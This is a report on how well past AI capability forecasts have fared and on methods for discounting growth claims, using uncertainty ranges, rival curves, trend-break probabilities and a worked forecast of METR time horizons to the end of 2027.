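Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, predicted in 2025 that AI would be writing 90% of code between June and September of that year. In an autumn 2025 analysis for Redwood Research, Greenblatt judged that this had not happened. A high share of AI-written code also does not necessarily mean a large gain in productivity. Anthropic's staff reported that Claude was making them only 20–40% faster, even though it probably wrote most of the code they kept. Anthropic's larger prediction, that AI will match or exceed Nobel Prize winners in most fields by late 2026 or early 2027, is still open. Greenblatt gave it about a 6% chance and proposed calling it wrong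 if it has not come true by July 2027.

*Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), from the website AI Forecast Ledger, marks four of its five settled forecasts as misses. The misses include Amodei's forecast, Elon Musk's that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, and Sam Altman's that agents would join the workforce that year. These grades and Todd's finding that company leaders were only slightly too optimistic can both be right, because a forecast that comes true six months late counts as a miss on the website but as a small error for Todd. The website also picks the "loudest" predictions, which are likely to be among the boldest.

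The scenario AI 2027 is easier to grade because it gives many numerical predictions with dates. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) compared the pace of change in each quantity with the scenario and found that, overall, progress was about 65% as fast as predicted. At that pace, an event that the scenario placed a year after publication would arrive after about 18 months.

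| Prediction | Scenario | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, by mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| An AI company valued at $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| OpenAI's yearly revenue rate, end of 2025 | $18 billion | about $20 billion |

The coding score rose by only 2.5 of the 13 points forecast in the scenario. Progress on time horizons was at 66% of the pace shown in the published graph, but that graph contained an error. Progress was at 104% of the pace that the model should have produced.

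In a second grading in summer 2026, Lifland and colleagues estimated overall progress at 70–90% of the scenario's pace. They had dropped some older predictions by then, including the missed coding score, so the rise isn't purely due to faster progress. Their worst quantitative miss was public attention to AI, which had not risen in the survey they used. The scenario also predicted that China's government would merge the country's AI projects by mid-2026, but they saw no sign of this.

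### Solar power and the slowdown that kept not coming

Solar power shows how wrong forecasts can be when they assume that exponential growth will soon level off. People who expect an AI trend to flatten often argue that every exponential does this. For many years, the main long-range scenarios in the International Energy Agency's yearly *World Energy Outlook* had annual solar installations staying close to their level at the time or rising slowly. The energy researcher Auke Hoekstra drew a well-known chart of successive editions, in which each projection starts higher than the last and then runs nearly flat.

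Actual annual installations rose from about 17 gigawatts in 2010 to around 50 in 2015, 140 in 2020 and more than 400 in 2023. At the 2010 rate, the world would have added about 170 gigawatts over the following ten years, but it added roughly 700.

In the agency's partial defence, it presents its scenarios as descriptions of what would follow from a given set of government policies, not as forecasts. But many readers used them as forecasts, and the scenarios erred in the same direction in edition after edition. For anyone planning a power grid or a coal mine, assuming a slowdown was a strong and costly bet, even though it looked cautious.

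Nothing physical can grow exponentially forever, so exponential trends do level off in the long run. But a forecast that one will level off soon is as loosely stated as any growth law in AI unless it gives a ceiling or a date. Suppose that AI's time horizon follows a logistic curve and is now doubling every four months. If the ceiling is ten times today's level, the inflection point comes in about 13 months, when horizons are five times as long as now. If the ceiling is a thousand times today's level, it comes in about 40 months, when horizons are 500 times as long. Forecasters could say that the exponential is about to level off in either case, even though they would expect very different levels of AI capability.

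A claim with no date can also be impossible to disprove. Luu's *How accurate have Ed Zitron's AI skeptic predictions been?* examines a 2024 talk in which Zitron, a prominent AI critic, called Meta "kind of a dying company". Meta's revenue grew 22% in 2025 and 30% in the first half of 2026, but Luu notes that someone could still argue that Meta is dying and just hasn't died yet. By contrast, Ge and colleagues' S-curve for time horizons had a turning point and a ceiling, so data from later models could show it was wrong.

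Solar power is also a famous case because the trend lasted. A forecaster who had been as optimistic about hydrogen or about capturing carbon dioxide from the air would have been badly wrong by 2024.

### What so short a record can support

The record contains fewer independent tests than it seems to. On the four AI questions in the 2022 tournament, the experts gave the actual results two to four times as much probability as the superforecasters did. All four results came from the same improvement in language models. If they amount to a single test, the ratio is only about three. If the questions were independent, the ratios would multiply to about 65, which would be strong evidence that the experts understood AI better. Most of Todd's questions likewise depend on whether the faster trend that began in 2024 would continue.

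Forecasting questions also tend to cover abilities that are improving. Researchers write benchmarks that current models fail but later ones might pass, and forecasters prefer to ask about scores that are already rising. Sarma and colleagues report that scores on leading benchmarks often reach their maximum within two years of the benchmark's release. They also list the lack of settled forecasts among the field's main weaknesses. Abilities that barely improve have fewer benchmarks, and so fewer forecasts that could turn out too high.

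How accurate a forecast looks also depends on when it is scored. In August 2025 Greenblatt found that progress had been slower than expected, but in October 2026 Todd found that it had been faster.

For forecasts of one to two years, extending the recent rate has done at least as well as expert judgement, and assuming a slowdown without a specific reason has usually made forecasts worse. Forecasts of the 50% time horizon at the end of 2026 based on the long-run rate were too low by a factor of about two. Many plans would still work despite an error of that size.

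That success doesn't show that longer forecasts will be accurate. Suppose that a quantity doubles every year for ten years and then stops growing. Each year, a forecaster extends the latest growth rate one year ahead and five years ahead. Both sets of forecasts are correct until growth stops. Then one of the one-year forecasts turns out too high, by a factor of two, and five of the five-year forecasts turn out too high, the worst by a factor of 32.

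Almost all the settled AI forecasts cover less than four years, and most cover less than two. The one long extrapolation with a clear result, OpenAI's 2018 trend in training compute, was thousands of times too high within five years. Accuracy on short forecasts also doesn't show whose long forecasts to trust. In the 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between people's short-run accuracy and their views on the risks humanity faces by 2100. Expert opinion on the distant future is also unstable. Sarma and colleagues note that the median forecast for when machines will outperform people at every task moved 13 years earlier, to 2047, between two surveys a year apart.

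## How much to discount a growth claim

To discount a growth claim, forecasters can write it out in full, test it against rival curves, set the width of the forecast, allow for a break in the trend, give each conversion step its own uncertainty, and record the result so that someone can score it. The six steps below follow the six questions at the start of the report, but they end in a range of numbers instead of a verdict.

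### Write the claim out in full

A full growth claim names the quantity, the data, the period, the curve and the conditions. "AI's abilities double every few months" has none of these. A usable version is "On METR's tasks, which are mostly software, the length of task that the best public AI completes half the time doubled about every 3.6 months among recent models, up to November 2026. Length is the working time a task takes skilled people."

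A growth claim is precise enough when two readers would calculate the same number from the same data. The claim that internet traffic doubled every 100 days fails this test, because some people meant one company's capacity and others meant all traffic.

Small differences in definition can move a forecast by decades. Sarma and colleagues point out that the same group of AI researchers gave a median date of 2047 for machines outperforming people at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. Changing only the question's framing could move answers by 10 to 15 years.

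The quantity must also have meaningful multiples, or its growth can't meaningfully be called exponential. The essay *general capability and capabilities generally have no good y* argues that benchmark scores may only rank models. A model that scores 80% is probably better than one that scores 40%, but the scores don't show that it is twice as good. Hours of human work do have meaningful multiples, which is one advantage of time horizons, although each doubling in hours may not be the same increase in difficulty.

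### Refit the claim and test it

The next step is to fit several curves and compare their predictions on held-out data. Nagy and colleagues have done this for technology costs with six simple laws.

| Law | What cost depends on | Result on later data |
|---|---|---|
| Wright | Cumulative production | Best forecasts overall |
| Wright, lagged | Cumulative production a year earlier | Close to Wright |
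| Moore | Time | Close behind, somewhat worse at long range |
| Goddard | Production in the current year | Worst at short range |
| Sinclair, Klepper and Cohen | Cumulative and current production | Worse at long range |
| Nordhaus | Time and cumulative production | Large, erratic errors, so dropped |

The two laws that combined two causes did no better than the simpler ones. Nagy and colleagues blame overfitting, since an extra constant lets a curve fit noise in past data. They also found that differences between technologies were about ten times as large as differences between laws. Knowing how erratic a trend has been is therefore more useful than finding the perfect formula.

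More flexible models can also predict time-horizon data less well. METR originally gave each AI its own slope for how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Nguyen and Fithian found that a single slope shared by all the AIs predicted held-out results better on all but one of 12 measures. A separate flexible curve for each AI had not beaten the shared slope in METR's tests, but one flexible curve shared by all of them did.

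Those tests held out tasks, not later years. They support a method of measuring horizons, but they can't show that horizons will keep growing at the same rate. Testing the trend requires holding out the most recent models and predicting their horizons from those of earlier models.

Ideally, one curve clearly predicts later data better than the others. If several predict it equally well, the forecast can still be sound as long as they agree at the target date. If they disagree there, the forecaster should keep them all and give each a weight.

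Mixing the curves' forecasts is better than averaging their dates. In Moss's reanalysis of METR's data, the three growing curves give an average date of March 2028 for a one-month horizon. That average leaves out the fourth curve, which almost never reaches one month. If a forecaster gives the growing curves 30% each and the fourth 10%, the mixed forecast keeps a chance of about 10% that AI never reaches the target. The curves fit the data too similarly to determine these weights, so the weights have to come from other evidence.

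Mixing curves also helps less than it might seem when their errors are similar. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) found that the errors of Moore's and Wright's laws had the same sign and similar size in the vast majority of cases. Averaging two equally good forecasts reduces the typical error by 29% if their errors are independent, but by less than 3% if the errors have a correlation of 0.9.

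### Set the width

*How predictable is technological progress?* (Farmer and Lafond, 2015) gives a simple way to calculate how wide a forecast's range should be. It treats the logarithm of a technology's cost as a random walk with drift, which means that each year the logarithm changes by an average amount, the drift, plus a random shock. The shocks don't cancel out, so a bad year leaves costs higher in all later years than they would otherwise have been.

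Suppose a forecaster estimates the drift from m past steps and forecasts τ steps ahead. If each shock has variance σ², the variance of the forecast error is

σ²(τ + τ²/m)

The first term comes from future shocks, which add up one by one. The second comes from the error in the estimated drift. That estimate has a variance of σ²/m, and projecting it τ steps ahead multiplies the variance by τ².

The table uses m = 6 and an invented σ of 0.3, which means that a typical yearly shock is about 35%.

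| Steps ahead | From future shocks | From the estimated drift | Total factor | 95% range, either way |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.2 | 1.2 | 1.9-fold |
| 2 | 2 | 0.7 | 2.7 | 2.6-fold |
| 4 | 4 | 2.7 | 6.7 | 4.6-fold |
| 6 | 6 | 6 | 12 | 7.7-fold |

When a forecast reaches as far ahead as the record goes back, the two sources of error are equal. Beyond that point, uncertainty about the growth rate is the larger source.

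Dividing the record into shorter periods does not narrow the range. If six years of data and a two-year forecast are counted as 72 months and 24 months, the factor rises to 24 + 24²/72 = 32. But each monthly shock has a twelfth of the variance of a yearly one, and 32/12 is about 2.7, the same as with yearly data. Counting every new AI model as a separate step would be a worse mistake, because 20 models released in two years still cover only two years.

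Two corrections make the range wider. The first replaces the normal distribution with Student's t distribution, which has fatter tails, because σ is uncertain when estimated from only six steps. This raises the last figure in the table from 7.7-fold to about 14-fold. The second is needed because successive shocks tend to go in the same direction. When Farmer and Lafond tested their method, the squared errors were about twice as large as the simple formula predicted, and they added a term for this.

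Their test covered 53 technologies, including transistors, solar panels, polystyrene and Japanese beer. They made 6,391 forecasts up to 20 years ahead, each using only six years of data. With the extra term, the errors grew much as the theory predicted as the forecasts looked further ahead. Forecasts based on longer records had smaller errors, at least up to 16 past steps, the longest they examined in detail.

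Over 33 years, solar panel prices fell by an average of about 10% a year, with a σ of 0.15. Farmer and Lafond calculated a roughly 5% chance that panels would cost more in 2030 than in 2013. Without the term for repeated shocks, the chance would have been about 1%.

The test probably understates the risk of choosing a trend that fails, which matters for AI. Farmer and Lafond started with 66 technologies and dropped 13 whose costs had not fallen significantly over the full record. A forecaster at the time would not have known which ones to drop. The remaining technologies also improved slightly less than forecast at the longest ranges.

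They also found that faster-improving technologies were more erratic, with σ roughly equal to 0.02 plus 0.76 times the yearly rate of improvement on a logarithmic scale. For a time horizon that grows tenfold a year, this gives a σ of about 1.8, or a typical shock of sixfold. That figure is a long extrapolation, because the fastest technology in the data, DNA sequencing, improved at little more than a third of that rate. Measured horizon growth has also been much steadier than this figure implies. The relation is therefore a reason to distrust narrow forecast ranges for fast trends, but it shouldn't be used to calculate the ranges.

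If 80% ranges are a good width, about eight in ten outcomes should fall inside them. The ranges are too narrow if far fewer do, and too wide to be useful if nearly all do.

### Add a chance that the trend breaks

A forecast range calculated from a period of steady growth leaves out the chance that the growth rate itself changes. METR's series has had one clear change of pace in about seven years, around 2024. If such changes come at random, that rate implies a 14% chance of another in the next 13 months. But a single event is weak evidence, consistent with a chance anywhere from below 1% to almost 60%.

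Growth can depart from its trend in either direction. It could slow, as *METR Time Horizons* predicted, but a related measure, the time horizon of models that answer without writing out any reasoning, has already risen faster than expected. According to *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon*, researchers using data up to April 2026 expected this horizon to pass 7 minutes by 2028 and reach 30 by the end of the decade. GPT-6 Astra's was probably 15 to 40 minutes. The test was almost too easy for the model, so the estimate is rough, but even its lower limit of 8 minutes exceeds the 7 minutes expected by 2028.

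A break in the trend is worth including when the forecaster can name a cause and an early sign of it, such as falling investment in chips. If the forecaster allows for breaks in only one direction, the discount becomes a prediction of slower or faster progress.

Forecasters can also count trend breaks twice. Farmer and Lafond's data include technologies whose trends changed, so their measured errors already reflect such breaks. A forecaster who uses errors from that kind of test to set the width of a forecast range should not widen it again for the full chance of a break.

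### Give each conversion step its own range

Each conversion step multiplies the forecast by an uncertain factor. On a logarithmic scale the factors add, and if their errors are independent, so do their variances. If two factors could each be off by 2.5-fold in either direction, their product could then be off by about 3.7-fold. If both errors always go the same way, the product could be off by about 6.3-fold.

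The best evidence for a factor is a direct measurement of the step. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), researchers randomly assigned participants one of two AI models and gave them eight hours to make a training program run faster. With the newer model, Claude Fable 5, people needed about 4.4 hours to match what others achieved in eight with Opus 4.6, a 1.8-fold speed-up. This measures the step from a better model to faster work, which a benchmark score can't do. But the study was a pilot with one easily measured task, and it compared two AI models rather than AI with no AI.

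Models with high capability scores can also fall short at real work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met Epoch's standard for an employee, not even the two that scored highest on its capabilities index.

A forecaster should worry if a conversion factor comes only from intuition or has changed over time. If it has changed, the forecast should include a trend for the factor itself, with an uncertainty range and a probability that the trend will break.

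### Record the forecast

The record should state the quantity, the source that will settle it, the date, several percentiles and the conditions. Cotra's January forecast for 2026 is a good model because it gave percentiles, so anyone can see how far off it was.

Forecasts should be scored with a proper scoring rule, under which forecasters expect the best score when they state what they believe. One such rule scores a forecast by the natural logarithm of the probability it assigned to what happened. Someone who believes an event is 80% likely can expect an average score of −0.50 by saying so. Claiming 99% would lower the expected score to −0.93, because the penalty for being confidently wrong is large.

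The record should also list what would prompt a new forecast before the date arrives. For example, Sarma and colleagues suggest reconsidering long timelines if AI completes several-week software projects unaided or automates more than half of AI research.

### A forecast worked through

Suppose someone in spring 2026 wanted to forecast the best AI's 50% time horizon at the end of 2027, 20 months later. METR put Claude Mythos Preview's horizon at 16 hours or more. Starting from 16 hours, the forecast is about 750 hours if the horizon doubles every 3.6 months (5.6 doublings) and about 116 hours if it doubles every seven months (2.9 doublings).

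The two results differ by a factor of 6.5, and so do the ends of METR's interval for the starting value (8.5 and 55 hours). The low start with the slow rate gives 62 hours, and the high start with the fast rate gives about 2,600, a 42-fold range. This assumes that both errors go in the same direction. If they are independent, the range is about 14-fold.

Faisal reports a newer starting value of roughly 40 hours for GPT-6 Astra, and only 13 months remained when METR published its update in November. Growth from 40 hours over that period would reach about 490 hours at the fast rate and 145 at the slow one. The rise from 16 to 40 hours in seven months implies a doubling time of 5.3 months, between the two rates, though METR had changed its tasks and the 16-hour figure was a minimum.

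The next table adds a 10% chance that growth stalls and a 10% chance that it speeds up. The recent rate gets most of the weight because extending recent rates has worked best over one or two years.

| Path until the end of 2027 | Weight | Central horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Doubling every 3.6 months | 60% | 490 hours |
| Doubling every 7 months | 20% | 145 hours |
| One more doubling, then a stall | 10% | 80 hours |
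| Doubling every 2 months | 10% | 3,600 hours |

Every path should also include the uncertainty in its starting value. The 40-hour figure has no published interval, so the forecast uses the width of the Mythos interval, about 2.5-fold either way. This may be slightly too narrow, since ErnestScribbler found that METR's intervals widen by 14% after accounting for uncertainty in the human times.

The mixture has a median of about 400 hours, or ten working weeks, and an 80% range of 94 to about 1,600 hours. The discount has lowered the central forecast only slightly from the simple extrapolation of 490 hours, which is well inside that range. If METR's final measurement has an independent error as large as the one at the start, the range widens to roughly 85 to 1,800 hours.

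This forecast applies to tasks like METR's. To convert it to ordinary work inside an AI company, the forecaster needs to divide the horizon by a workplace factor. Greenblatt estimated that horizons there were a third to a half as long as on METR's tasks, while rough figures from OpenAI's data imply an 18-fold gap. A factor of 6, with an 80% range of 2 to 18, covers both estimates.

| Forecast for the end of 2027 | 10th percentile | Median | 90th percentile |
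|---|---|---|---|
| 50% horizon on METR's kind of task | 94 hours | 400 hours | 1,600 hours |
| 50% horizon on work inside an AI company | 11 hours | 63 hours | 390 hours |

The conversion step raises the ratio between the top and bottom of the range from 17 to 35. A forecast for 80% success would need a larger factor because Naam found wider gaps at that level.

OpenAI's internal 50% horizon provides a check on the second row that doesn't rely on METR's tasks. It was about 2.2 hours in October 2026 and had been doubling every five months. Extending that trend to the end of 2027 gives 15 hours, inside the range but near the bottom. A cautious forecaster might therefore use a larger workplace factor or let it grow over time.

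### Grades for the main claims

The table grades each claim on the six questions. "Good" means the evidence supports ordinary use of the claim, "fair" means the claim needs a wider range, and "poor" means it can't support a numerical forecast on that point alone. The grades for reach and conversion depend on how people typically use the claim, so a poor grade for conversion doesn't matter to someone who forecasts only the measured quantity.

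| Claim | Quantity | Rival curves | Other data | Mechanism | Reach | Conversion | Adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moore's law, two-year doubling | Good | Fair | Fair | Fair | Fair | Poor | Use 2 to 2.5 years, and forecast transistors rather than speed |
| Metcalfe's law, n² | Poor | Poor | Poor | Fair | Poor | Poor | Try exponents from 1 to 3, so that doubling the users multiplies value by 2 to 8 |
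| Sarnoff's law, n log n and the cube law | Poor | Poor | Poor | Fair | Poor | Poor | Treat as rivals within the same range |
| Reed's law, 2ⁿ | Poor | Poor | Poor | Poor | Poor | Poor | Reject for revenue |
| Internet traffic doubling every 100 days | Poor | Poor | Poor | Poor | Poor | Poor | Reject after 1996 |
| Hyperbolic population growth | Good | Poor | Poor | Poor | Poor | Good | Reject |
| Scaling laws for loss | Good | Fair | Good | Fair | Fair | Poor | Vary the loss floor, and keep to a tested training recipe |
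| Benchmark scores predicted from loss | Fair | Fair | Poor | Fair | Fair | Poor | Test each benchmark separately |
| S-curve for reinforcement learning | Good | Good | Fair | Fair | Fair | Poor | Limit forecasts to about twice the fitted compute |
| Training compute growing 5-fold a year | Good | Fair | Fair | Good | Fair | Fair | Use 2.5-fold to 6-fold, conditional on investment |
| Algorithmic efficiency growing 3-fold a year | Fair | Poor | Poor | Fair | Fair | Poor | Use at least 1.5-fold to 64-fold |
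| Falling price of a fixed ability | Fair | Fair | Poor | Fair | Fair | Poor | Name the test and score, since rates run from 9-fold to 900-fold a year |
| Time horizons doubling every 3.6 months | Fair | Poor | Fair | Poor | Fair | Poor | Use 3.6 to 7 months, a 2.5-fold error in level and a chance of a break, then a workplace factor |
| AI progress that keeps accelerating | Fair | Poor | Poor | Fair | Poor | Poor | Include as one weighted path, with separate evidence for each stage of the loop |
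| Intelligence as the log of resources | Poor | Poor | Fair | Fair | Poor | Poor | Replace with a scaling law for loss |
| Super-exponential value of intelligence | Poor | Poor | Poor | Fair | Poor | Poor | Replace with a task-based estimate |

Time horizons get only a "fair" for other data because there is little independent evidence, and METR reported that the trend is somewhat sensitive to which tasks are in the suite.

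### Whether the weights are arbitrary

Nobody measured the 60%, the 20% or the two 10% weights, so the final range is partly an opinion presented as a calculation. One change of pace in seven years isn't enough to determine the chance of a break, and two careful people would choose different numbers.

Every forecast uses weights, whether or not it states them. Extending the 3.6-month trend without comment gives that path 100% and every other path zero, and the evidence supports those weights even less than the ones in the table. When the weights are written down, a critic can change one and see how the forecast changes. The table lists weights for the time horizon on tasks like METR's, and its last column gives the chance that the horizon passes 167 hours, about one working month, by the end of 2027.

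| Weights | 10th percentile | Median | 90th percentile | Chance of passing a month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As in the forecast above | 94 hours | 400 hours | 1,600 hours | 78% |
| No chance of a break | 127 hours | 400 hours | 830 hours | 84% |
| Chance of a break doubled to 40% | 74 hours | 400 hours | 3,600 hours | 71% |
| Weights of the 3.6- and 7-month rates swapped | 77 hours | 180 hours | 1,400 hours | 53% |

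The chance of a break hardly affects the median, because the forecast splits it evenly between faster and slower growth, but it changes the top of the range more than fourfold. The choice between the two growth rates affects the median much more than the top of the range. It is therefore more useful to examine the chance of a break when preparing for an extreme outcome, and the current doubling time when making a central estimate.

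The weights also matter only if they change a decision. A company that would act if month-long horizons were more than 50% likely should act under all four sets of weights. If its threshold were 75%, it should act under the first two sets but not the last two. In that case the evidence doesn't settle the matter, and the company should look for a plan that works either way or, if it can, wait for METR's next measurements.
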